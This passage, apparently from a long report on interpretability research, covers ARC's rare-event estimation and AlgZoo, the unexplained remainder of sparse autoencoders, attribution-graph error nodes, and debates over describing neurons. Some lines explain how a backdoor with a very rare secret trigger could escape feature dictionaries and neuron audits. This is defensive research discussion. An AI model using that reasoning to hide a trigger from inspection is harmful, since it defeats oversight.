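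The paper studies small versions of this problem, in which the rare output is a single token. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton reported that methods that use the model's internals do better than simple sampling. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that one earlier approach tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. That approach makes the activations uncorrelated and then treats them as independent, although their extreme values can still occur together. The 2026 paper instead estimates probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by breaking a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, a probability of one in 100 million could be the product of eight steps with a one-in-ten chance each.

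ARC has meanwhile moved to simpler networks. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported success on untrained networks with random weights. The method starts with the distribution of possible inputs and calculates how each layer changes its averages, variances and more complicated statistics, without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. With as much computation as a million samples would take, it could sometimes estimate the probability of a one-in-100-million output to within 30%.

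These networks have about 330,000 weights, more than the network for modular addition. But they are untrained, so they have no learned mechanism to explain. The method assumes that activations roughly follow a bell curve and tracks the simplest departures from it. Training can make more complicated departures important, and ARC expects to need some form of explanation to know which ones to track. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the full paper on this work, lists very deep networks, narrow networks and trained networks as open problems. Real data is another open problem, because the method needs a formula for the distribution of inputs and there is no formula for what people type into a chatbot.

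In 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on training, for networks with a single, very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained.

### AlgZoo

In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a set of small trained networks, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand neural networks completely. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

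ARC uses surprise accounting to judge full understanding, and here applies it to an estimate of a network's accuracy derived from its weights. An easier test is whether the estimate is as accurate as one from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. ARC has worked through three networks that find the second-largest number.

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | Result by ARC's tests |
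|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling, probably fully understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Fails both tests |

For the smallest network, the researchers divided the possible pairs of numbers into six regions. In each region, a simple formula gives the difference between the network's two output scores. In four of the regions, the right answer always gets the higher score. In the other two, the network gives the two numbers equal weight to within about one part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes only when the numbers are nearly the same. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The total surprise came to about 40 bits, which ARC thinks is plausibly the amount of optimization that selected the network.

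The number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the list, so checking them one at a time becomes impractical. For the network with 32 weights, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries. For the network with 432 weights, it looked for features instead.

That network has 16 neurons, and ARC found a clear role for five of them. Some of these five track the largest number so far with one recent number left out. This is a sensible way to find the second-largest number because, if leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest and the new maximum is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that was 99% accurate, but it has 22 neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it. The trained network's other 11 neurons have denser connections, and the small errors in ARC's description build up as the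 neurons become more complicated.

Readers who took up the challenge found more structure in the network. One described four neurons in terms of the largest number, the second-largest number and how long ago the largest appeared. Another divided the network's computation into a spiral pattern that records positions and a correction that depends on which of the two largest numbers came first. Both relied partly on watching the network run, and neither had estimated its accuracy from the weights alone.

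Size is only part of the difficulty. The transformers that pick the largest of four numbers have almost 20 times as many weights as the 432-weight network but use a much simpler mechanism, and a proof that guarantees far less than their true accuracy would not pass ARC's test of full understanding. Still, because language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, ARC argues that anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should practically be able to understand AlgZoo's networks first. It would regard matching sampling on the 432-weight network as a major breakthrough.

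Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, wrote in *Returning to ARC* that its plan depends on two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation in principle. He gives less than even odds that finding such explanations is not much harder than training the networks. He can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem but can't yet predict the rate from how the model works. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

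## What is in the part that remains unexplained?

Compact proofs have worked only on networks far smaller than a commercial language model. For larger models, researchers mostly rely on sparse autoencoders, which always leave an unexplained remainder.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4, 1) and its active features add up to (3, 3, 0). The remainder is the difference, (0, 1, 1). Its squared length is 2 and the activation's is 26, so the features leave out about 8% of the activation's squared length. Adding the remainder back to the features' sum restores the model's exact behaviour, but the remainder is only an unlabelled list of numbers.

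The unexplained part can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Each used fewer than 300 features per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance, which left up to 35% unexplained.

### Why researchers called it dark matter

Chris Olah used the phrase "dark matter" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) to describe features too rare for an autoencoder to find. One of Anthropic's autoencoders had found 13 million features, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah reasoned that each neighbourhood must have at least a hundred such places, so the model probably had at least a hundred times as many features as the autoencoder had found. He compared the autoencoder to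 a telescope that shows the brightest stars first. Most features might be like dark matter, which astronomers first knew of only through its influence on things they could see.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dark matter" for all the variance that an autoencoder fails to explain. This is a different quantity from the number of features the autoencoder misses, because a feature that is active once in a billion tokens adds almost nothing to the average unexplained variance. Rare features could still be active often in total. Templeton and colleagues speculate that features may follow Zipf's law, under which the thousandth most common feature is a thousand times rarer than the most common one. If so, the features ranked from 12 million to 1.2 billion would together be active about as often as those ranked from 1,200 to 120,000.

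The remainder could also contain things that are not missing features at all. Each possibility predicts something different.

| Possible content | What researchers should see if it is there |
|---|---|
| Rare features | A longer list of features captures more of the remainder |
| Features that are not single directions | The autoencoder covers one feature with many nearly identical directions |
| Mistakes by the autoencoder | Choosing better strengths for the same features shrinks the remainder |
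| Half-finished steps of a computation | Features from other layers help to predict the remainder |
| Noise | Removing the remainder does little harm |

Some features may not be single directions. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Olah did not think such features would require a new approach, as long as the model can still add them to other features and scale them to make them stronger or weaker.

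### Does removing it do more harm than noise?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee used autoencoders for GPT-2 small to test whether the unexplained part is noise. He replaced each activation in the residual stream with the autoencoder's version, then with a random point at the same distance from the original. Across 2 million tokens, the autoencoder's version changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point, depending on the layer. The difference remained when he changed the activation at only one token, so errors building up over a passage could not fully explain it.

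This seemed to show that autoencoders make unusually harmful errors. But Engels and colleagues report that this gap disappeared in two follow-up studies, which used a baseline that moved the activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction. A likely explanation is that real activations hardly vary in most random directions, so moving an activation in those directions has little effect on the model. Gurnee's original baseline was therefore probably too weak. The autoencoder's errors still do harm, but apparently only about as much as other realistic changes of the same size.

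### How much of the remainder is predictable?

Engels and colleagues tried to predict the unexplained part of an activation from the activation itself, using autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted linear formulas, in which each predicted number is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, to 150,000 of about 247,000 activations and tested them on the rest.

The formulas usually accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the remainder's squared length, though they did worse in the first and last few layers. They accounted for 15% to 72% of the variation in the remainder itself. A missing feature would make the remainder partly predictable. For example, if an autoencoder has no feature for Texas, the Texas direction will end up in the remainder whenever it is active, and a linear formula can detect that direction in the activation.

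The researchers then compared autoencoders of different sizes that had about the same number of active features per token. In the middle layers, the predictable part shrank as the autoencoders grew, but the unpredictable part remained a roughly constant share of the variance. In a made-up example, a small autoencoder might explain 70% of the variance, leaving a predictable 12% and an unpredictable 18%, while a much larger one might explain 78%, leaving 4% and 18%. In other layers, the unpredictable part also seemed to shrink somewhat, but the researchers had too few autoencoders to be sure.

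Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had already found that the formula that best fitted their autoencoders' errors levelled off above zero. They suggested that activations might contain something denser than ordinary features, such as random noise. But Engels and colleagues found that adding back either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the remainder reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the model makes some use of the unpredictable part too.

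They also trained new autoencoders on each part of the remainder to look for features. The autoencoder trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of that part's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. This fits the idea that the unpredictable part contains fewer missing features, but the differences are small.

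Poorly chosen feature strengths account for only a little of the unexplained variance. When the researchers kept the same features but chose their strengths with a slower, more careful method, the unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, and the unpredictable part of it hardly changed.

### How large a dictionary would it take?

Templeton and colleagues measured how large an autoencoder's dictionary, its list of features, has to be to include a particular concept. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and found the five features most active on the last token. The model then described what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

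Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million features. Only about 12 million of those features were active at any point in a sample of 10 million tokens. The researchers called the rest dead, though a real feature that is active once in 100 million tokens would usually count as dead by this test.

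They then checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature if its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, this is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features to have a 50% chance.

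The computation needed to train an autoencoder is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of training text. If learning each feature takes a fixed number of examples, the amount of text must also grow in proportion to the number of features, so the computation grows with the square of that number. Going from 12 million live features to a billion, about 83 times as many, would then take about 7,000 times as much computation for one layer. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of all the features. They expected that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computation than training the model itself, unless someone found far more efficient methods.

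A concept can still appear in an explanation without having its own feature. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Some features also cover more than their most common examples. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to both abstract discussion of security vulnerabilities and vulnerable code, which gives some hope of recognising rare dangers through more common concepts. But a secret trigger phrase that never appears in the autoencoder's training text has a frequency of zero, so by the frequency rule no dictionary would be large enough to give it its own feature.

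### Would the extra features go to new concepts?

A larger dictionary may use its extra directions on concepts it already covers. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small autoencoders on points around a circle. An autoencoder could cover the circle with 4, 8 or 24 directions. With more directions, each covered a smaller arc, and the autoencoder did slightly better at its training objective. If many real features work like this, an autoencoder might keep dividing up common ones instead of learning rare ones.

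Michaud and colleagues describe the trade-off with two numbers. The frequency of the *i*th most common feature falls as *i*^−(1+α), and the loss from a feature covered by *n* directions falls as *n*^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features the autoencoder discovers grows in proportion to its dictionary. If β is smaller, a dictionary of size *N* discovers a number of features proportional only to

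*N*^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a dictionary ten times larger would capture only about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was multidimensional and all the others were single directions. That one feature took up most of the 100 million directions in the dictionary, which captured only 3 million features as a result.

Michaud and colleagues can't say whether this happens in real models, because they don't know how common real features are or what shapes they have. When the features in their toy data also varied in strength, the autoencoders soon stopped adding directions. If real features vary in the same way, the problem may be minor.

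### Error nodes in attribution graphs

The unexplained remainder is harder to deal with when researchers trace a computation through every layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the graph for the Dallas prompt. The method replaces the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder to produce what is called a replacement model. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

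A replacement model on its own is a rough substitute for the original. The best one for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the researchers excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and errors can build up from layer to layer.

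To study a particular prompt, the researchers keep the original model's attention patterns and add an error node at each layer and token to correct these errors. The result, called a local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is no evidence that the explanation is right, because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss, however bad the features are.

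Error nodes have no inputs in the graph, so researchers can't trace an answer back to the prompt through them. Ameisen and colleagues measure the effect with two scores. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt without going through an error node. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The replacement score is lower because some influence is lost to error nodes at each step of a path. If every step took 20% of its input from error nodes, researchers could trace 64% of the influence back through two steps, but only 33% through five.

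Pruning a graph to make it readable increases the part it leaves unexplained. For one prompt about an acronym, the graph's completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default amount of pruning), and 0.58 with 27 nodes.

Larger dictionaries improved both scores, but with diminishing returns, and they did not make the replacement models more faithful. When the researchers changed an activation in both the local replacement model and the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, then diverged over the following layers. With larger dictionaries, the effects matched slightly less well in direction and much less well in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is how the local replacement model handles normalization, a step that rescales activations. If they are right, adding more features would not fix that part.

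The error nodes do not account for everything the graphs fail to explain. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for the letter B but did not explain how the model knew that 1945 was right. Attention heads had carried out that important step, and the method does not explain how they did it. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this limitation made a graph essentially useless. This helps explain why Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism.

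### What error nodes might be doing

A preliminary report from an AI Safety Camp project, *what is the functional role of sae errors*, examines error nodes in a Gemma 2 2B circuit for matching verbs to subjects. For example, the model has to continue "The girls that the assistants hate" with "go" instead of "goes". The circuit used a separate autoencoder for each part of each layer. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream damaged the circuit much more than removing those for the MLP and attention layers.

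The project's participants guessed that the important error nodes contain intermediate steps of a computation. A model might build a feature such as "plural subject" over several layers. An autoencoder trained on one layer would capture the feature only once it was complete, and the earlier steps would end up in the error nodes. The participants call this speculative and did not entirely agree on it.

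Templeton and colleagues had also suspected that models spread features over several layers, and cross-layer transcoders are partly an attempt to deal with this. Engels and colleagues found some supporting evidence in Gemma 2 9B. They used the outputs of autoencoders for earlier parts of the model to predict the remainder at a later layer, and could account for up to about 10% of it. Computation spread over layers may therefore explain part of the remainder, but most of it is still unaccounted for.

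### Can a small remainder be ignored?

The parts of the remainder affect the loss roughly in proportion to their size, on average, so a small remainder should usually have little effect on average loss. But a high fraction of loss recovered can still correspond to a large drop in effective compute, as it did for the autoencoder trained on GPT-4's activations.

Even a small remainder can contain several complete features. If 300 features explain 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, each accounts for about 0.22% on average. A remainder of only 1% could hold four more features of that size on every token, if they do not overlap. In the Dallas experiment, replacing one small group of features was enough to change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

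The unexplained part of a model may matter even when the rest can reproduce the model's usual answers. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of a language model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce its most likely predictions. Safety researchers also care about outputs that are normally very unlikely, and the parts left out could affect those.

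Bushnaq and colleagues provide a clearer warning. They searched for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces, which are comparable to a remainder, and the worst combinations did far more harm than switching pieces off at random. These combinations were artificial changes, though, and do not show that any ordinary prompt would have the same effect.

A small remainder also does not show that the features are right. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares autoencoders for trained models with those for models with random weights. In many settings, both kinds had similar reconstruction errors, and automatic tests rated their features as similarly interpretable. So an autoencoder can leave a small remainder and have features that seem to make sense even when the network has learned nothing.

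## If most neurons can be described, is the model understood?

Sparse autoencoders leave a remainder because they only approximate the model's activations. Describing every one of the model's own MLP neurons would leave no remainder in those layers. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, and the layer's output is the sum of these contributions.

This suggests another standard for a complete explanation:

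description coverage = parts with a good description ÷ all parts

The share of neurons described depends on which neurons researchers count and what they accept as a description. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons were never active on a large and varied collection of text. Suppose 70% of a layer's neurons are inactive and researchers find good descriptions for half of the rest. Their coverage is 50% if they exclude the inactive neurons, 15% if they count them as undescribed, and 85% if they accept "never active" as a description. Coverage also gives every neuron the same weight, so missing the one neuron behind a dangerous behaviour lowers it no more than missing any other.

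### Why researchers moved away from neurons

Researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing. Then they found neurons that respond to several things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They call these neurons polysemantic. When a polysemantic neuron is active, researchers can't tell from that alone which of its triggers is present.

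Early attempts to describe neurons automatically went badly. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7%, captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activation. Superposition seemed to explain why, and many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. In January 2026, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues) still treated polysemanticity as widespread and proposed using several AI agents per neuron, because a single description often misses some of the concepts a neuron responds to.

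### Ninety percent with one main job

Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reopened the question in October 2026. Cammarata started the 2023 project at OpenAI and works at Goodfire, an AI startup that studies interpretability. He now argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition.

In many recent models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A positive activation adds the neuron's vector to the residual stream and a negative one subtracts it, so the two signs, or poles, can have different jobs. Cammarata's figures count poles rather than neurons. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions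 of parameters.

Under superposition, features can share a neuron simply because they don't interfere, so the neuron's triggers may have nothing in common. But Cammarata thinks that during training, neurons mostly start responding to things related to their existing triggers. One neuron that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its triggers were unrelated.

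Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an early image model that interpretability researchers had studied closely, using a better design but the same size and training data. Those researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original model's last layer. In the retrained model, he found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an even older image model, neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This result is compatible with Cammarata's account, since he blames InceptionV1's messy layers on flaws in its design.

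The 90% depends on several judgements, as Cammarata acknowledges. One is how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. One neuron activates most strongly on text about the *Titanic*, but more weakly on other topics, including other voyages and steam engines. Another judgement is whether responding to similar idioms in two languages, for example, counts as one job or two. The tools also make mistakes. One tool missed that some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", because it used only earlier text. Cammarata doesn't think a single score matters much, and says he kept one because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number.

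Part of the rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore comes from a change in the test rather than from progress. The 2023 test required a short description to predict most of the variation in a neuron's activation. Cammarata's audit tests whether the neuron has one main function. A neuron that responds only to the *Titanic*, but with a strength that varies between mentions for reasons nobody can describe, would fail the first test and pass the second.

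Even by his figures, a model with a million neurons would have 40,000 to 80,000 poles that nobody understands yet, and any of them could be part of a backdoor.

### What neurons add to the output

Many older descriptions of neurons covered only what makes them active. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also looks at what each neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These triggers look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the token "John". An existing automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

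Shone and Dunlap, working through Anthropic's Fellows Program, used this approach to answer three older objections to studying neurons. The first is that neurons have several unrelated meanings. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They read these contributions with the Jacobian lens, which translates activity at a model's intermediate layers into words, so the 1% figure depends on the accuracy of those translations. The lens averages estimates from many token positions, and Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average.

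Another objection is that representations change from layer to layer, so a description that fits at one layer might not fit at the next. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

They partly concede the last objection, that models spread facts over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. So a person can interpret each neuron's contribution, but still has to combine many of them to explain how the model recalls one fact.

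### How good are the descriptions?

Goodfire followed Cammarata's essay with a technical paper in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) stud​ied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. An MLP layer in such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

Tigges and colleagues first asked how many activations matter. For each token, they removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. This suggests that a description can focus on strong activations. The neurons removed for one token may still need descriptions, though, because they may be among the strongest on the next.

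A 2.9% rise in loss is also larger than it sounds. It would raise a loss of 2.0 nats to 2.058, and by the refitted Chinchilla law, a model can reach 2.058 with only about a fifth of the original's training compute.

The researchers then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output. They grouped similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic, such as a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode.

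Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways.

In the detection test, a judge model read a description of a neuron and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the inactive passages were random text, which makes the test fairly easy. Suppose a neuron responds only to Colorado but its description is "US states". In a test with 100 passages about Colorado and 100 random ones, one of which mentions Ohio, the judge would get 199 out of 200 right despite the wrong description. Passages about other states would expose the mistake.

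A 5% error rate can also be a serious problem for rare events. If a neuron is active in one passage in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags 5% of inactive passages, it will raise about 500 false alarms for each real case.

In the simulation test, the judge used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token. Tigges and colleagues ablated the neuron and measured how much of the resulting damage these predictions could repair. For strong activations, the predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage. If ablation added 0.10 nats to the loss and at most 0.08 could be removed, a score of 73% would mean removing about 0.058 nats, or 58% of the total damage.

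This is the most demanding of the three tests, because the prediction has to work inside the model. But it measures only the damage from ablating one neuron. Simulating all the neurons at once would be much harder, since errors in one layer would affect the next.

A model used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Because the passages were new, this is good evidence that the descriptions identify real triggers. It can't show that a neuron has no other triggers, because the model wrote only about the trigger in each description.

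All three results fit the paper's general finding that descriptions work best where activations are strongest. Neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The 94% of activations in between each matter less, and the descriptions are less precise there.

### More neurons per token in larger models

Outside checks are especially valuable because Goodfire has a commercial stake in its findings. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

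The broadest check so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, posted in late November by a group using the name inneratom-ai (2026). They tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they measured how many neurons they had to keep per token, with the rest set to zero, to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 286,000 per token, compared with about 14,000 in the smallest. The number needed rose with model size in all four families of dense models, which are models without separate experts.

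| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A falling share means that as models get larger, a greater fraction of the model is idle on any one token. The number better indicates how long an explanation would be, because it counts the contributions someone would have to consider to account for one prediction.

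The fixed limit of 2.9% is probably too lenient for the larger models. By the refitted Chinchilla law, a 2.9% rise in loss from 3.0 nats leaves a model with about two-thirds of its effective compute, while the same rise from 2.0 nats leaves only a fifth. A limit based on effective compute would be stricter for models with lower losses, so they would need to keep even more neurons. However, all of the models might need to keep fewer neurons if the others were replaced with their averages instead of zero.

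The group also found that Goodfire's 92.2% figure excludes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token and which Goodfire left untouched. Goodfire's rule keeps 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. When the shared expert's neurons are counted too, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. A better rule, which ranks all the neurons together, needs 12%, which is still sparse but less so than the headline figure.

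None of this tests Cammarata's claim that 90% of poles have one main job. A model could need 286,000 neurons per token even if every one of them were easy to describe. inneratom-ai plan a separate labelling study to check the 90% figure.

### Which texts were the descriptions tested on?

Researchers can describe what a neuron does only on the texts they examine. Shone and Dunlap list this among the reasons the field gave up on neurons. They cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which explanations changed with the dataset.

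The choice of data can make neurons look more selective than they are. The 23-model study found that expert neurons seem unusually selective when researchers measure them only on the tokens the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The group has not yet repeated this check on the model Goodfire studied, where the router's choices depend much less on the token.

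In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but asked which prompts and documents it had used. The critic argues that interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate new and unexpected behaviour, so success on familiar text is weak evidence. They want to see results on random gibberish, odd tokens that make models misbehave, system prompts, and prompts designed to break a model's safety training. They also suggest giving the model observations from a randomly generated process and asking it to predict the next one. A description such as "mentions of Colorado" may be little help there, because the pattern exists only in the prompt.

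The critic also proposes that an explanation should, at minimum, predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Goodfire's detection test doesn't show whether an explanation meets this standard, because it concerns whether a neuron is active, not what the model will do.

More text would help only up to a point. If a neuron has a second function that appears once in 100 billion tokens, a collection of 10 billion tokens has about a 90% chance of missing it. The neuron would then seem to have only one function, and its description would pass every test on that collection. An attacker who planted a backdoor would choose a trigger at least that rare.

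### A dictionary of neurons is not yet an account of the model

Olah has compared a neural network to a compiled computer program, with the weights as the program and the neurons or features as its variables. Someone who knew what every variable stood for could read the program much more easily, but would still have to read it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, likewise divides the full-understanding agenda that Anthropic's team long pursued into two tasks: decomposing a model into interpretable components and describing how those components interact.

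Two networks can have the same neuron descriptions and behave differently. Suppose each has a neuron for Texas, a neuron for questions about capitals, and a later neuron that promotes "Austin". In one network, the later neuron activates only when both of the others are active, while in the other, either is enough. If the test texts mention Texas only in questions about its capital, and include no questions about other capitals, all three neurons get the same descriptions in both networks. But when someone asks for the capital of France, only the second network promotes "Austin".

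Tigges and colleagues do go beyond a dictionary by tracing the neurons immediately before and after the one they are describing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* goes further and traces whole behaviours. It reports that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were nearly enough to make verbs agree with their subjects. Small groups of neurons also carried out the steps from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and changing those neurons changed the answer. Earlier studies had found neurons much less useful for this, partly because they examined an MLP layer's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons themselves gave circuits about 100 times smaller.

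The figures of 200 neurons and 286,000 neurons, the latter for the largest Gemma 3 model, measure different things in different models. The 200 neurons only have to reproduce a preference between two forms of a verb, with neurons outside the circuit held at their average values, while the 286,000 have to preserve nearly everything about the prediction. For a single token, 286,000 neurons form about 40 billion pairs to check for interactions. Nobody has yet shown how to combine accounts of single behaviours into an account on that scale.

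The signals that pass between neurons may be harder to interpret than the neurons themselves. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition among neurons but something like it in the residual stream, where the need to save space is much greater. If so, each neuron might have a clear function while the signals between neurons still overlap.

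Neuron descriptions also leave out the attention heads. Even with a perfect description of every neuron in Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers would not have known how its attention heads picked out 1945 in the question about the Second World War.

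## Is "full understanding" well defined for a large model?

Even if researchers described every neuron and attention head in a model and traced every connection between them, they couldn't call this a full explanation without a way to tell that it was the right one and that nothing was missing. Critics have given several reasons to doubt that such a test is possible for a large model.

### Several explanations of one small network

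XOR is a simple function that takes two inputs, each on (1) or off (0), and answers yes if exactly one is on. A made-up network could compute it with three neurons. The neuron *s* adds the inputs, *p* is 1 only when the first input alone is on, and *q* is 1 only when the second alone is on. The network answers yes if *s* + 3*p* + 3*q* is more than 2.5.

| Inputs | *s* | *p* | *q* | Total | Answer |
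|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | No |

Someone who treats any value of *s* above 0 as "on" will call it an OR gate, because it is on when at least one input is, while someone who treats only 2 as "on" will call it an AND gate. A third person could leave *s* out of the explanation, since *p* and *q* give the right answers without it. All three explanations fit every possible input.

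Trained networks can also have many explanations that fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then listed every possible circuit inside it. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, they could label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates in about 536 ways. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and swapped activations between inputs to search for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including matches for both algorithms.

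Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further.

These counts make the disagreement look larger than it is, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate explanation. Running a circuit on its own is also a weak test, because half of a redundant mechanism can pass it. But two different algorithms passed the stricter swapping test in the same network, and preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

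### When any algorithm fits any network

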